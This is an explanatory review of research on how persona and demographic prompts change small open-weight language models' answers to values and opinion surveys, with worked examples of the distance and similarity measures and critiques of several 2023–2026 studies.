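# How Personas and Prompt Wording Change the Social and Moral Answers of Small Open-Weight Language Models

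## What is being measured when a language model answers a survey in character?

A persona prompt tells a language model to answer as a described person, such as a retired Catholic man or a 34-year-old woman who finished secondary school. Researchers also call it a demographic prompt when the description lists only traits such as age, sex or education. They ask a model survey questions about values, norms and politics once per description, then treat the replies much like those of a human sample. They do this because surveying people is slow and expensive, some groups are hard to recruit, and a simulated sample would let a team try out a questionnaire before fielding it.

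Researchers developed the method in 2022 and 2023. Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave OpenAI's model GPT-3 short life stories based on the traits of real participants in American surveys, and called the collected answers "silicon samples". The simulated answers came close to the human ones for some questionnaires and some parts of the population, according to Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. Argyle's team called this kind of match "algorithmic fidelity".

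*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. The team compared nine models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls with those of the American public and 60 demographic groups. Without a persona, every model was further from the general public than even the least typical of the 60 groups. The team then steered the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models moved somewhat closer to the target group, but they still matched some groups better than others. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, on questions where members of any real group disagree.

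### Why researchers use small open-weight models

Outsiders could use those early models only through their owners' online services. Much of the later work uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the models. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has; GPT-3 has 175 billion. Small models, those with up to about 14 billion parameters, need little equipment. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, ran thirteen of them, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a single graphics card.

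Downloadable models are appealing partly because of their cost and partly because another team can repeat an experiment on the same unchanged file. A company can change or withdraw an online model at any time, and an update can shift its simulated survey answers.

Open weights also let researchers see the probabilities behind an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A researcher who runs the model can stop at the point where the answer belongs, read the probabilities of "1", "2" and so on, and rescale them to add up to one. The result is a response distribution, which gives each answer option's share of the probability. The researcher can instead let the model write its answer, once or repeatedly, or have it write out a whole distribution in percentages. The choice of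 method matters because a model's written answer does not always agree with its option probabilities.

Schwager and colleagues tested only small models, and they acknowledge that their results cannot show whether commercial models have the same problems.

Many open-weight models come in two versions. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a survey question with another question. An instruct model is the same model after further training to follow instructions, often using human ratings of its replies. Persona studies mostly use instruct models because "answer as this person" is an instruction.

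### The human references

A simulated answer needs something to stand against, and four questionnaires recur in this literature.

The World Values Survey has asked people about their social, political, economic, religious and cultural values in waves since 1981, in more than 120 countries according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. The General Social Survey covers only the United States, but in more depth. According to NORC's *About the GSS*, it has questioned nationally representative samples of adults since 1972 on subjects such as civil liberties, crime, morality and tolerance between groups. Both surveys publish individual respondents' answers and traits, so a researcher can build a persona from a real person's record and compare the model's reply with the answer that person, or that person's group, gave. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) does this with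 1,000 respondent profiles and 55 questions from the World Values Survey.

The Big Five Inventory is a personality questionnaire, not an opinion survey. People rate 44 short statements on a five-point scale, and their ratings give scores for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. A typical item, from the University of British Columbia's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* page, is "I see myself as someone who is talkative."

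The Political Compass Test is a public website with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". As Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) describe in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, respondents pick one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral choice, and a weighted sum of their answers places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Critics have questioned the test's theoretical grounding. It is also weak for persona research because its human answers come from whoever visits the site rather than from a sampled population. Researchers can use a compass score to tell that a model's answers moved, but not whether they moved closer to those of any real group.

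### One prompt, with and without a persona

The prompt below is a simplified version of those Taday Morocho and colleagues used, with a question from their selection of World Values Survey items. Read from top to bottom, the middle column is the complete persona prompt, and the right-hand column is its no-persona control.

| Part | Persona prompt | No-persona control |
|---|---|---|
| Description | You are a woman of 34. You finished secondary school and work part time. Answer as this person would. | (nothing) |
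| Task instruction | Choose one option and reply with its number only. | Choose one option and reply with its number only. |
| Question | How much confidence do you have in the United Nations? | How much confidence do you have in the United Nations? |
| Answer options | A great deal (1), quite a lot (2), not very much (3) or none at all (4) | A great deal (1), quite a lot (2), not very much (3) or none at all (4) |

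The control is useful only if the persona description is the sole difference between the two prompts. In the templates that Taday Morocho and colleagues print, the persona version also includes a statement that the model is a survey respondent and an instruction not to add commentary. The control omits both and words the request for a number differently. A model can react to the wording of the task as well as to the persona, so these small differences might account for some of the gap between the two versions.

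The description can take several forms. Santurkar and colleagues tried giving the trait as the answer to an earlier survey question, stating it in a short free-text biography, and telling the model to pretend to belong to the group. Other researchers write fuller characters, such as a persona used by Schwager and colleagues, a 28-year-old who likes street photography and yoga and puts off reviewing her finances. Such a portrait may well change a model's answers, but no survey has a subgroup of people like her, so their accuracy is hard to check. A list of age, sex and education is less detailed, but the model's answers can be compared with those of real respondents who fit it.

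### Default, movement and accuracy

The model's answer to the control prompt is its default, the answer it gives when it hasn't been told whom to imitate. The difference between its answers to the two prompts is the movement, or how far the description shifts the answer. Neither measure uses human data, so to learn whether the shift was an improvement, a researcher has to compare both answers with those of people who fit the description. In this literature, value alignment is how closely the model's answers match those people's. It always has to be measured against a named group, because no single set of answers could match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

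Much confusion comes from mistaking how far a persona moves a model's answers for how accurately those answers represent real people. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) measured movement. They gave the Political Compass Test to seven open-weight models under 200,000 invented personas and recorded how far the answers spread from each model's default. They used the personas as a stress test, not as a sample of any population.

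A persona can change many of a model's answers without making them much more accurate. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) gave 17 models the demographic profiles of human annotators and asked them to judge texts for toxicity, sentiment, stance and hate speech. In the most extreme cases, the profiles changed more than 80 percent of a model's judgements, but the largest gain in accuracy was 8 percentage points. A persona that changes nothing can also give an accurate answer if the group's views are already close to the model's default.

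The way researchers score accuracy can also make personas look more effective than they are. For each question, Santurkar and colleagues kept whichever of their three persona styles matched the group best, then compared the result with a single default answer. The best of three tries tends to beat one try even if the persona description adds no useful information, so the modest gains they found are, if anything, too high.

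### Measuring how far apart two sets of answers are

Comparing averages is the simplest way to compare a model with a group, but it can mislead badly. For example, if a group's answers on a five-point scale are split evenly between options 2 and 3, the mean is 2.5. The mean is also 2.5 if half the answers fall on option 1, a quarter on option 3 and a quarter on option 5. The first group is lukewarm, while the second has committed people at both ends.

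Earth mover's distance, also called 1-Wasserstein distance, detects the difference. If each distribution is pictured as piles of earth along the scale, the distance is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of scale steps it travels. Here, the 0.5 on option 2 moves one step down to option 1, which takes 0.5 units of work. Half of the 0.5 on option 3 stays, and the other 0.25 moves two steps up to option 5, which takes another 0.5. The distance is 1.0 step.

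On an ordered scale, a quicker way to compute it is to add up the shares from left to right in each distribution, take the gap between the two running totals at each option, and sum the gaps.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second distribution | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Running total, first | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
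| Running total, second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Santurkar and colleagues turn the distance into a similarity score between 0 and 1. With N answer options, the largest possible distance is N − 1 steps, so

similarity = 1 − distance / (N − 1),

averaged over all questions. The example gives 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

Earth mover's distance was chosen because survey options have an order that many other measures ignore. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-option scale. One model puts all its probability on the neighbouring option, "a fair amount", and another puts all of it on "not at all". A measure based only on overlap rates the two models as equally wrong. Under earth mover's distance, they are one step and three steps away from the group's answer, with similarities of 0.67 and 0. The method assumes that all steps on the scale are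 equally wide, which is a rough approximation for many attitude questions. Refusals need separate treatment because they have no place on the scale.

The same distance can measure how far a persona moves a model's answers and how close those answers are to the real group's. Suppose the first distribution above gives the answers of the group that a persona describes. By default, the model puts all its probability on option 3, which is 0.5 steps from the group, for a similarity of 0.875. The persona moves all of that probability to option 4, which is 1.5 steps from the group, for a similarity of 0.625. The persona therefore has a large effect, a full step, but in the wrong direction. Prompt sensitivity can be measured as the distance between the model's answers to two wordings of one prompt.

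Similarity scores can make predictions look better than they are. A guesser that assigns 0.2 to each of the five options is 0.9 steps away from that same lukewarm group and scores 0.775, slightly more than the polarised distribution in the example. Taday Morocho and colleagues therefore report how well random guessing does on their 31 questions. It matches a respondent's exact answer 27 percent of the time, but scores 0.54 on a related measure that gives credit for near misses. A model's score of 0.6 on that measure can be interpreted only by comparing it with the 0.54 from guessing.

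Even a perfect score on every question would not show that the simulated respondents resemble real ones. A sample can contain the right share of regular churchgoers and the right share of people who distrust the United Nations, and still combine these answers in ways that no human respondent does. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, test for this by treating each respondent's answers to 100 questions as one point. They measure the distance from each human respondent to the nearest simulated one, take the 95th percentile to focus on the humans who are poorly covered, and divide it by the same figure for distances among the humans themselves. A second human sample would score about 1, and higher scores are worse.

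On the World Values Survey, Google's Gemma-4-12B scored 1.20 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.27, where lower is better. A procedure that draws each answer independently from the human shares for that question, without modelling individual people, scored 1.16, though it had access to the human answers on which it was tested. All six models in the study did worse than this procedure under the main settings, including a 70-billion-parameter model and two commercial ones. Some improved when the prompt contained all of a respondent's earlier answers, or when the model used more reasoning. None did as well as a statistical model fitted to the human data that also captured how pairs of answers are related.

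## Does adding a demographic description make the answers more accurate?

Taday Morocho and colleagues found that adding a demographic description barely improved the average accuracy of two small models. They took the records of 2,596 Americans from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and turned each one into a persona with up to eight attributes: sex, age, education, employment status, occupational group, income level, religion and ethnicity. Meta's Llama-2-13B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B then answered 31 questions, with and without the persona, on subjects such as trust in foreigners, immigration, confidence in institutions, religion and forms of government. Each model's run produced more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs.

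The team scored each answer against the one that the real respondent gave. Hard similarity is the share of exact matches. Soft similarity gives partial credit for near misses on questions whose options have an order. With N options, the credit for one answer is

soft similarity = 1 − |model's option − person's option| / (N − 1),

averaged over all answers. If a respondent has "quite a lot" of confidence in the United Nations (option 2 of 4) and the model picks "not very much" (option 3), hard similarity is 0 and soft similarity is 0.67. This is the same as the earth mover's similarity when each side puts everything on one option. Nine of the 31 questions have no such order, and on those the two measures coincide.

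| | Hard, no persona | Hard, persona | Soft, no persona | Soft, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.621 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.391 | 0.398 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| Random guessing | 0.273 | – | 0.537 | – |

Adding the persona gave Llama four fewer exact matches per thousand answers and Qwen seven more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both models clearly beat guessing, but they did so even without any information about the respondent.

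The no-persona prompt is identical for every respondent, so a model gives the same answer for nearly everyone, and its hard similarity is roughly the share of Americans who hold that view. If 45 percent of Americans have "quite a lot" of confidence in the police, a model that always gives that answer is right 45 percent of the time. A persona can improve on that only if it helps the model correctly distinguish people who hold different views. In this test, the personas spoiled about as many answers as they corrected.

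The model answered each prompt only once, at a low temperature, which makes its word choice less random. With so many answers, chance should barely move the overall average. But the team didn't try paraphrases, and rewording a template or removing the small mismatches between the two could easily shift a difference of 0.007 in either direction. Neither template mentions the United States, so the prompts also didn't specify which country's respondents to imitate.

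### What the average hides

Adding a persona barely changed accuracy on most of the 31 questions but changed it a lot on a few, and the changes were larger in Qwen than in Llama. On the question about confidence in the United Nations, the persona raised hard similarity in both models but soft similarity only in Qwen. Llama gave the exact answer more often with the persona, but soft similarity also counts how far off the wrong answers are, and Llama's were far enough off to cancel the gain.

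The effect also varied across demographic groups. The table below gives hard similarity for some of the groups that Taday Morocho and colleagues report, with group sizes from the Llama run.

| Group | People | Llama, no persona | Llama, persona | Qwen, no persona | Qwen, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm owners | 4 | 0.411 | 0.387 | 0.336 | 0.395 |
| Orthodox Christians | 15 | 0.308 | 0.319 | 0.328 | 0.371 |
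| Buddhists | 27 | 0.347 | 0.360 | 0.409 | 0.383 |
| Lower education | 45 | 0.329 | 0.362 | 0.337 | 0.361 |
| Low income | 506 | 0.347 | 0.366 | 0.369 | 0.385 |
| Medium income | 1,595 | 0.379 | 0.367 | 0.398 | 0.403 |
| Higher education | 1,148 | 0.384 | 0.375 | 0.413 | 0.413 |

The biggest shifts tend to occur in the smallest groups, where they are least reliable. The four farm owners gave at most 124 answers in total, so Qwen's six-point increase amounts to about seven answers.

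The income groups are large enough to give more reliable results. Without a persona, both models fit people on medium incomes better than people on low incomes. Adding the persona nearly closed this gap in Llama, from 0.032 to 0.001, but more than a third of the narrowing came from a worse fit for the medium-income group. In Qwen, the fit improved for both groups and the gap shrank less. A researcher who looked only at Llama's overall score would conclude that the persona had no effect and miss the change in the gap between income groups.

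### An early warning about change without accuracy

In 2023, Beck and colleagues similarly found no significant correlation (−0.16) between the share of judgements that changed and the gain in accuracy across the 17 models that judged texts from an annotator's point of view. They also found no text whose label changed in every model, so the effect of a description depended heavily on the model.

Adding a demographic description improved accuracy most clearly on toxicity and sentiment. The gains were modest when the team gave the model an annotator's true profile and asked for that annotator's rating. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT went from 43 to 44 percent correct on toxicity and from 34 to 37 percent on sentiment. On stance detection, where the task is to decide whether a text supports or opposes something, the two best models mostly did worse with a description.

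Some of the larger gains may have little to do with demographics. Five of the seven datasets had no information about the annotators, so Beck and colleagues borrowed profiles from one of the toxicity datasets, prompted the model with five of them for each text and took a majority vote. On one set of news comments, this raised the accuracy of Meta's OPT-IML-30B from 58 to 64 percent, even though the profiles described people who had never rated those comments. The vote itself is a likelier cause, because combining the answers to five varied prompts can cancel out some of the errors from a single prompt. A majority vote over five paraphrases of the no-persona prompt would have been a fairer comparison.

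Later studies bear out this warning, and they also test whether the trouble lies in the choice of attributes.

### Which attributes, and how many?

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) prompted five models with every combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets of human ratings. The models were Gemma3-12B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The toxicity dataset had eight attributes: age, education, gender, parenthood, LGBTQ status, political affiliation, race and the importance of religion. The sentiment dataset had nine, including income and living situation. The politeness and offensiveness datasets each had five: age, education, gender, occupation and race. The emotion dataset had seven, including country, field of study and parents' occupations.

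For the first four tasks, the team measured agreement with the human annotators using quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. A miss of two steps on the rating scale counts four times as much as a miss of one. Emotions have no order, so the team used accuracy for that task. The table shows each model's score with no description, followed by its score with all attributes in the description.

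| Task | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.230 → 0.231 | 0.275 → 0.258 | 0.157 → 0.240 | 0.100 → 0.072 | 0.276 → 0.271 |
| Sentiment | 0.388 → 0.305 | 0.347 → 0.281 | 0.337 → 0.267 | 0.265 → 0.227 | 0.419 → 0.401 |
| Politeness | 0.372 → 0.393 | 0.349 → 0.239 | 0.435 → 0.375 | 0.244 → 0.119 | 0.448 → 0.365 |
| Offensiveness | 0.248 → 0.175 | 0.186 → 0.117 | 0.205 → 0.205 | 0.101 → 0.087 | 0.243 → 0.223 |
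| Emotion | 0.726 → 0.626 | 0.560 → 0.554 | 0.603 → 0.623 | 0.357 → 0.301 | 0.483 → 0.601 |

The full description lowered the score in 19 of the 25 cases, though some drops were tiny. It raised the score in five and left one unchanged. It was not the best choice for any model on any task.

Shorter descriptions did better. Giving LGBTQ status and political affiliation together raised Mistral's score on toxicity from 0.276 to 0.323. Age alone raised Mistral's accuracy on emotions from 48 to 61 percent, and race alone raised Qwen's score on offensiveness from 0.205 to 0.256. Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks at one to three attributes and then declines.

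That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the team compares the best score for each number of attributes. Eight attributes can form 28 pairs and 56 triples, but only one full set. The best of 56 noisy scores will usually beat a single one, even if adding attributes makes no difference. Comparing the full set with no description avoids this problem, so it gives stronger evidence that long demographic lists do harm.

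The prompt without a description asks the model to rate a text, while the others ask how a person with certain traits would rate it, so the task changes along with the description. On politeness, Llama scored 0.349 without a description, between 0.237 and 0.282 with any one attribute, and 0.239 with all five. Mistral fell from 0.448 to between 0.349 and 0.370 with one attribute, and scored 0.365 with five. Most of the drop appeared with a single attribute, whichever one it was. This suggests that switching from rating a text to predicting someone else's rating may have lowered the scores. A prompt asking how "a person" would rate the text, with no traits given, could have tested this, but the team's baseline did not include one.

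Gemma was the exception on politeness. Each of the five attributes raised its score when added alone, and the gains over the baseline of 0.372 were significant for gender (0.408), occupation (0.411) and race (0.407). The full set of attributes still beat the baseline. On the emotion task, however, every description made Gemma less accurate, and adding only a person's field of study lowered its accuracy from 73 to 42 percent.

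Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested whether the attributes that most affect human ratings are also the most useful in a prompt, and found no significant link for any model on any task. They propose that an attribute helps when its subgroups react to the same words in similar ways. Gender is far from meeting this condition on sentiment, where words that push women's ratings one way tend to push men's the other, so they argue that no single persona prompt can suit both groups. But each prompt names one gender, so a model that had learned this pattern could follow it, and the tested models may simply not have learned it. The correlations behind the proposed explanation are also uncertain because each task has only five to nine attributes.

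### Why other studies find a clearer gain

Some researchers find that personas help and others don't, partly because they measure different things. Suppose 60 percent of people answer yes to a question and 40 percent answer no. A model that always answers yes matches 60 percent of individuals, but its distribution of answers is badly wrong. If it answers no for a random 40 percent of people, its distribution is perfect, but it matches only 52 percent of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Personas make a model's answers more varied, so they can improve the distribution even if they give the model no useful information about the people.

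*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a large proprietary model, on a Dutch panel. Exact matches with individuals' answers rose from 47.8 percent with no persona to 50.7 percent with 34 background variables, and the distance between the model's and the humans' response distributions fell by almost 30 percent. Adding a summary of each person's earlier survey answers and the most relevant of those answers raised exact matches to 53.1 percent. So a much stronger model with four times as many attributes improved slightly at the individual level, while Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B showed almost no improvement.

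Small models can show the distributional gain too. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight Llama and Qwen models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, on American and German surveys. For each question, they built personas from five of the respondent's other survey answers. On average, these personas brought the models' response distributions closer to the human ones than using no persona did, regardless of how the team selected the five answers. The personas worked better on questions that divide people than on those where nearly everyone agrees. Without a persona, the models did better where nearly everyone agrees, which makes sense if their default answers are close to the majority view.

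The best personas in that study used the answers most closely related, statistically, to the question. Those could be attitudes as well as demographics, and finding them requires human data on the same question the model is supposed to predict. The result is consistent with the failure of a fixed list of eight traits, because it shows how well a persona can work when someone has already identified which facts matter.

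A plain country label may account for some of the reported gains. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet predict how demographic groups' answers were distributed in five American survey datasets. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of the predicted distribution that would have to move to match the real one. Stating the group's one defining attribute, such as "You are Male", reduced the error on four of the five datasets. On the General Social Survey, the error fell from 0.169 to 0.151, but "You are from USA" alone reduced it to 0.160. The country label achieved at least half of the improvement on all four datasets. Richer personas derived from film reviews or shopping histories rarely did better than the single attribute.

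Adding a demographic description can also lower the average error while still representing the groups poorly. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, asked 640 simulated Koreans to choose between two positions on eight policy questions. With OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the average gap from the real survey was 41 percentage points with no persona, 39 with "you are a Korean citizen", 30 with four demographic attributes and 31 with a full life story. The demographics evidently helped, but the human answers were so evenly divided that predicting a 50–50 split on every question would have missed by only 9 points on average. On housing policy, adding the demographics moved the share choosing one position from 49 percent, close to the human 53 percent, to 97 percent.

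The full personas also failed to show which groups were more supportive. GPT-6-sol got the direction of the difference right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with ten ties. None of the six models tested got more than 51 right.

### Would values work better than demographics?

Age, sex and education may not be enough to make the answers more accurate, because they are weak proxies for what people believe. Fröhling and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hu and Collier, which found that persona variables usually explain less than 10 percent of the variation in human judgements on language tasks. Even a model that understood the demographics perfectly could therefore predict little of that variation from them.

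Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, therefore described people by their values. They used ten items from the World Values Survey that underlie the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places societies on two scales, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. They used another language model to turn each possible answer into a sentence beginning with "You". Each persona consists of the ten sentences that match one real respondent's answers. To predict a country's answers, they averaged the probabilities the model gave each answer option over many such personas.

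The team tested this on 35 other survey questions in ten countries, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They compared value personas with prompts that asked for a typical human, a typical inhabitant of the country, or a person with given demographics. The models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini families and included four small open-weight models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. Value personas had the lowest error in most combinations of model and country. The gains were largest for countries that the models otherwise represent poorly, such as Ghana, and smaller for those where the default was already fairly accurate, such as the United Kingdom.

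Describing the respondent's values in sentences worked better than listing their ten questions and answers. The sentences also worked better when the model that wrote them was instructed to prevent unwanted inferences, such as that somebody who opposes homosexuality must be conservative about everything. Adding nationality helped demographic personas a lot but value personas only a little, presumably because the values already contained much of the same information.

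Value personas are harder to build than demographic ones because a researcher can get age and education from a census but needs a survey to learn people's values. The test questions were also similar to the persona items. The map draws on attitudes to religion, authority and family, and the test asked about the importance of religion and whether divorce is justifiable. Some of the gain must come from inferring the answer to one question from the answer to a similar one, which is useful for filling in missing survey answers but less useful for replacing a survey.

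The error that Abels and colleagues report is also a forgiving one, the gap between the predicted and actual average answer for a country. The models' answers remained much less varied than people's. To correct this, the team adjusted each probability p for an option numbered r:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × exp(β × r).

A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, and β is set to keep the average answer unchanged. This brought the spread of answers much closer to that of human answers, but it cannot make the average more accurate, and it adds no information about who holds which view.

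Demographics and personal values together leave most of the variation in individuals' answers unexplained, and language models given both predict those answers less well than the information allows. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini a persona for each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, built from the respondent's demographics and 21 personal values. Over 15 attitude questions, the models' answers correlated only 0.28 and 0.26 with the respondents' own. A statistical model fitted to the human data using the same information explained about 19 percent of the variation in people's answers, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

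The two models instead gave something like the typical answer for the profile, far too consistently. Relative to the variation in human answers, the persona produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as it accounted for in people's. Real people with the same age, schooling and values disagree a great deal, but the models answered as if the description determined a person's answer.

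## Does the effect depend on model size?

Larger models usually change their answers more when given a persona, and they usually predict a group's answers better. But they don't reliably reproduce the variety of views within the group, and some exaggerate the differences between groups.

The clearest comparisons are between small and large models from the same family, because they share much of their design. *Alignment by Stereotyping*, by Qishuai Zhong and colleagues, tests Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. It also tests DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.1, and QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that reasons in writing before it answers.

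### Two families, small and large

The profiles of the 1,000 World Values Survey respondents listed age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. The 55 questions covered 11 subject areas, with five questions in each. Every model answered each question once per profile. Each model also answered every question 20 times without a profile, and the team used its most frequent answer as the default for all respondents.

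The alignment score is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and each respondent's 55 answers, averaged over all respondents. Correlation measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together, so a model that always picked one step higher than the respondent would still get a perfect score of 1. A model that chose the middle of the scale whatever the question would also correlate positively with most respondents, because the middle of a ten-point scale is a larger number than the middle of a four-point scale. Rescaling the answers first would prevent this, but the paper doesn't describe doing so for this score.

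The homogenization rate measures how often a model makes a respondent look more typical of their demographic group than they really are. For each group, the team defined a centroid as the list of median human answers to each question. They then measured the straight-line distance from the centroid to the respondent's real answers and to the model's answers. The rate is the share of respondents for whom the model's answers are closer.

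Suppose there are only two questions, the group's medians are 3 and 3, the respondent answered 1 and 4, and the model answers 2 and 3. The respondent's distance from the centroid is √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 and the model's is 1. Because the model is closer, this respondent counts towards the rate. When the team replaced the model's answers with those of another real member of the group, the rate was about 50 percent, which is the human baseline.

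| Model | Alignment, no profile | Alignment, profile | Change | Homogenization rate with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | −0.016 | 28.0% |
| Llama 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | +0.269 | 55.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | −0.049 | 69.4% |
| Qwen 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | +0.059 | 83.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | +0.215 | 66.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | +0.059 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | +0.029 | 80.8% |

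In both families, the profile slightly lowered the small model's alignment and raised the large model's. The large model also had the higher homogenization rate in each family, but the small Qwen homogenized more than the large Llama, so the rate depends on family as well as size. Qwen 7B scored 0.599 without a profile, close to the 0.617 that Qwen 72B reached with one.

A model could have a high homogenization rate even if the demographic details had no effect on its answers, because giving everyone the same moderate answers would also land it near the middle of most groups. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran a permutation test, shuffling the group labels among the respondents 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. If the rate with the real labels exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled rates, the model's answers follow the labels more closely than chance would explain.

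Llama 8B passed this test for one of the six attributes and Qwen 7B for three. The other five models passed for all six, even under a stricter threshold that corrects for running 42 tests. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the real rate exceeds the average shuffled rate. It averaged 0.73 for Llama 8B and 4.67 for Llama 70B, and 1.66 for Qwen 7B and 5.36 for Qwen 72B.

These scores show that demographics played some part in the larger models' answers, but not how large a part. With 1,000 respondents, a rate only a few percentage points above the shuffled rate can be several standard deviations above it, and the paper doesn't give the shuffled rates. Qwen 7B's rate is far above the human baseline but its z-score is low, so most of its homogenization probably comes from giving moderate answers for all respondents.

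Homogenization also isn't always a mistake. If a model is given only six facts about someone, its best guess is close to the typical answer of people who share those facts, so a very accurate predictor would have a high homogenization rate. That is a problem for a researcher who needs varied respondents, or for a company that wants to adapt a chatbot to one user, but it doesn't mean the model was wrong about the group.

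Exaggerating the differences between groups is a clearer error. The team measured it by dividing the distance between groups in the model's answers by the distance between the same groups in the human answers, so a ratio above 1 means the model exaggerated. The ratio was 0.521 for Llama 8B, which understated the differences, and 1.033 for Llama 70B, which came close to the human answers. Qwen exaggerated the differences at both sizes, with ratios of 1.397 and 1.457.

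### Why weak defaults go with large gains

Zhong and colleagues found that the models with the lowest default scores gained the most from a profile. Llama 70B had the lowest default score and the largest gain, and QwQ-32B had the second-lowest score and the second-largest gain. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such models rely on demographic stereotypes to make up for a weak "default culture", and that this reliance grows with model size.

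Most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. The gain is the profile score minus the default score, so a low default automatically makes the gain larger. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, discuss this problem, called mathematical coupling, in studies of how children's weight changes. If the default and profile scores have nothing to do with each other, the expected correlation is

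correlation(default, gain) = −s₁ / √(s₁² + s₂²),

where s₁ is the standard deviation of the default scores and s₂ that of the profile scores. When the two are equal, the result is −0.71. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on recovery after a stroke, gives this figure as the right point of comparison in place of zero.

Across the seven models, the default scores vary about twice as much as the profile scores, with standard deviations of 0.099 and 0.047. With these values, the formula gives a correlation of −0.91 between default score and gain if the default and profile scores are unrelated. The actual correlation is almost the same, at −0.92.

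Oldham's method avoids most of the problem by correlating the gain with the average of the two scores. For these seven models, the correlation is −0.65. This could reflect a real tendency, but with so few models, a correlation of this size would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

The five models other than Llama 8B and Qwen 7B all scored between 0.605 and 0.617 with a profile, whatever their default scores. Llama 70B's gain of 0.269 therefore mainly reflects its low default of 0.336. The team attributes that default to weaker knowledge of human values. But a profile of six demographic facts brought the model level with the other four, which suggests that it had the knowledge and the default prompt didn't elicit it.

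The two prompts also differ in their instructions. The system prompt without a profile calls the model a helpful assistant and asks for an answer from its "general perspective", while the one with a profile asks for precise, personalized responses and tells the model to analyze each question carefully. Some of Llama 70B's gain may come from this difference in instructions. The reported confidence interval, from 0.258 to 0.281, covers variation among respondents but not the effect of rewording either prompt.

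The small models' losses are also uncertain because the comparison favors the default answers. Each default answer is the most frequent of 20, which removes much of the randomness, while the profile answers appear to be single draws. Random errors lower a correlation, so the default has a larger advantage in a model that answers erratically. This could account for Llama 8B's loss of 0.016, but Qwen 7B's loss of 0.049 is harder to explain this way.

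### Does Llama 8B preserve individual differences?

Llama 8B's homogenization rate is 28 percent, far below the human baseline. This is not evidence that its answers reflected people's individual views, because two respondents with the same six attributes produce the same prompt, whatever their views. The alignment score also fell, and it would have risen if the answers had moved closer to each person's own.

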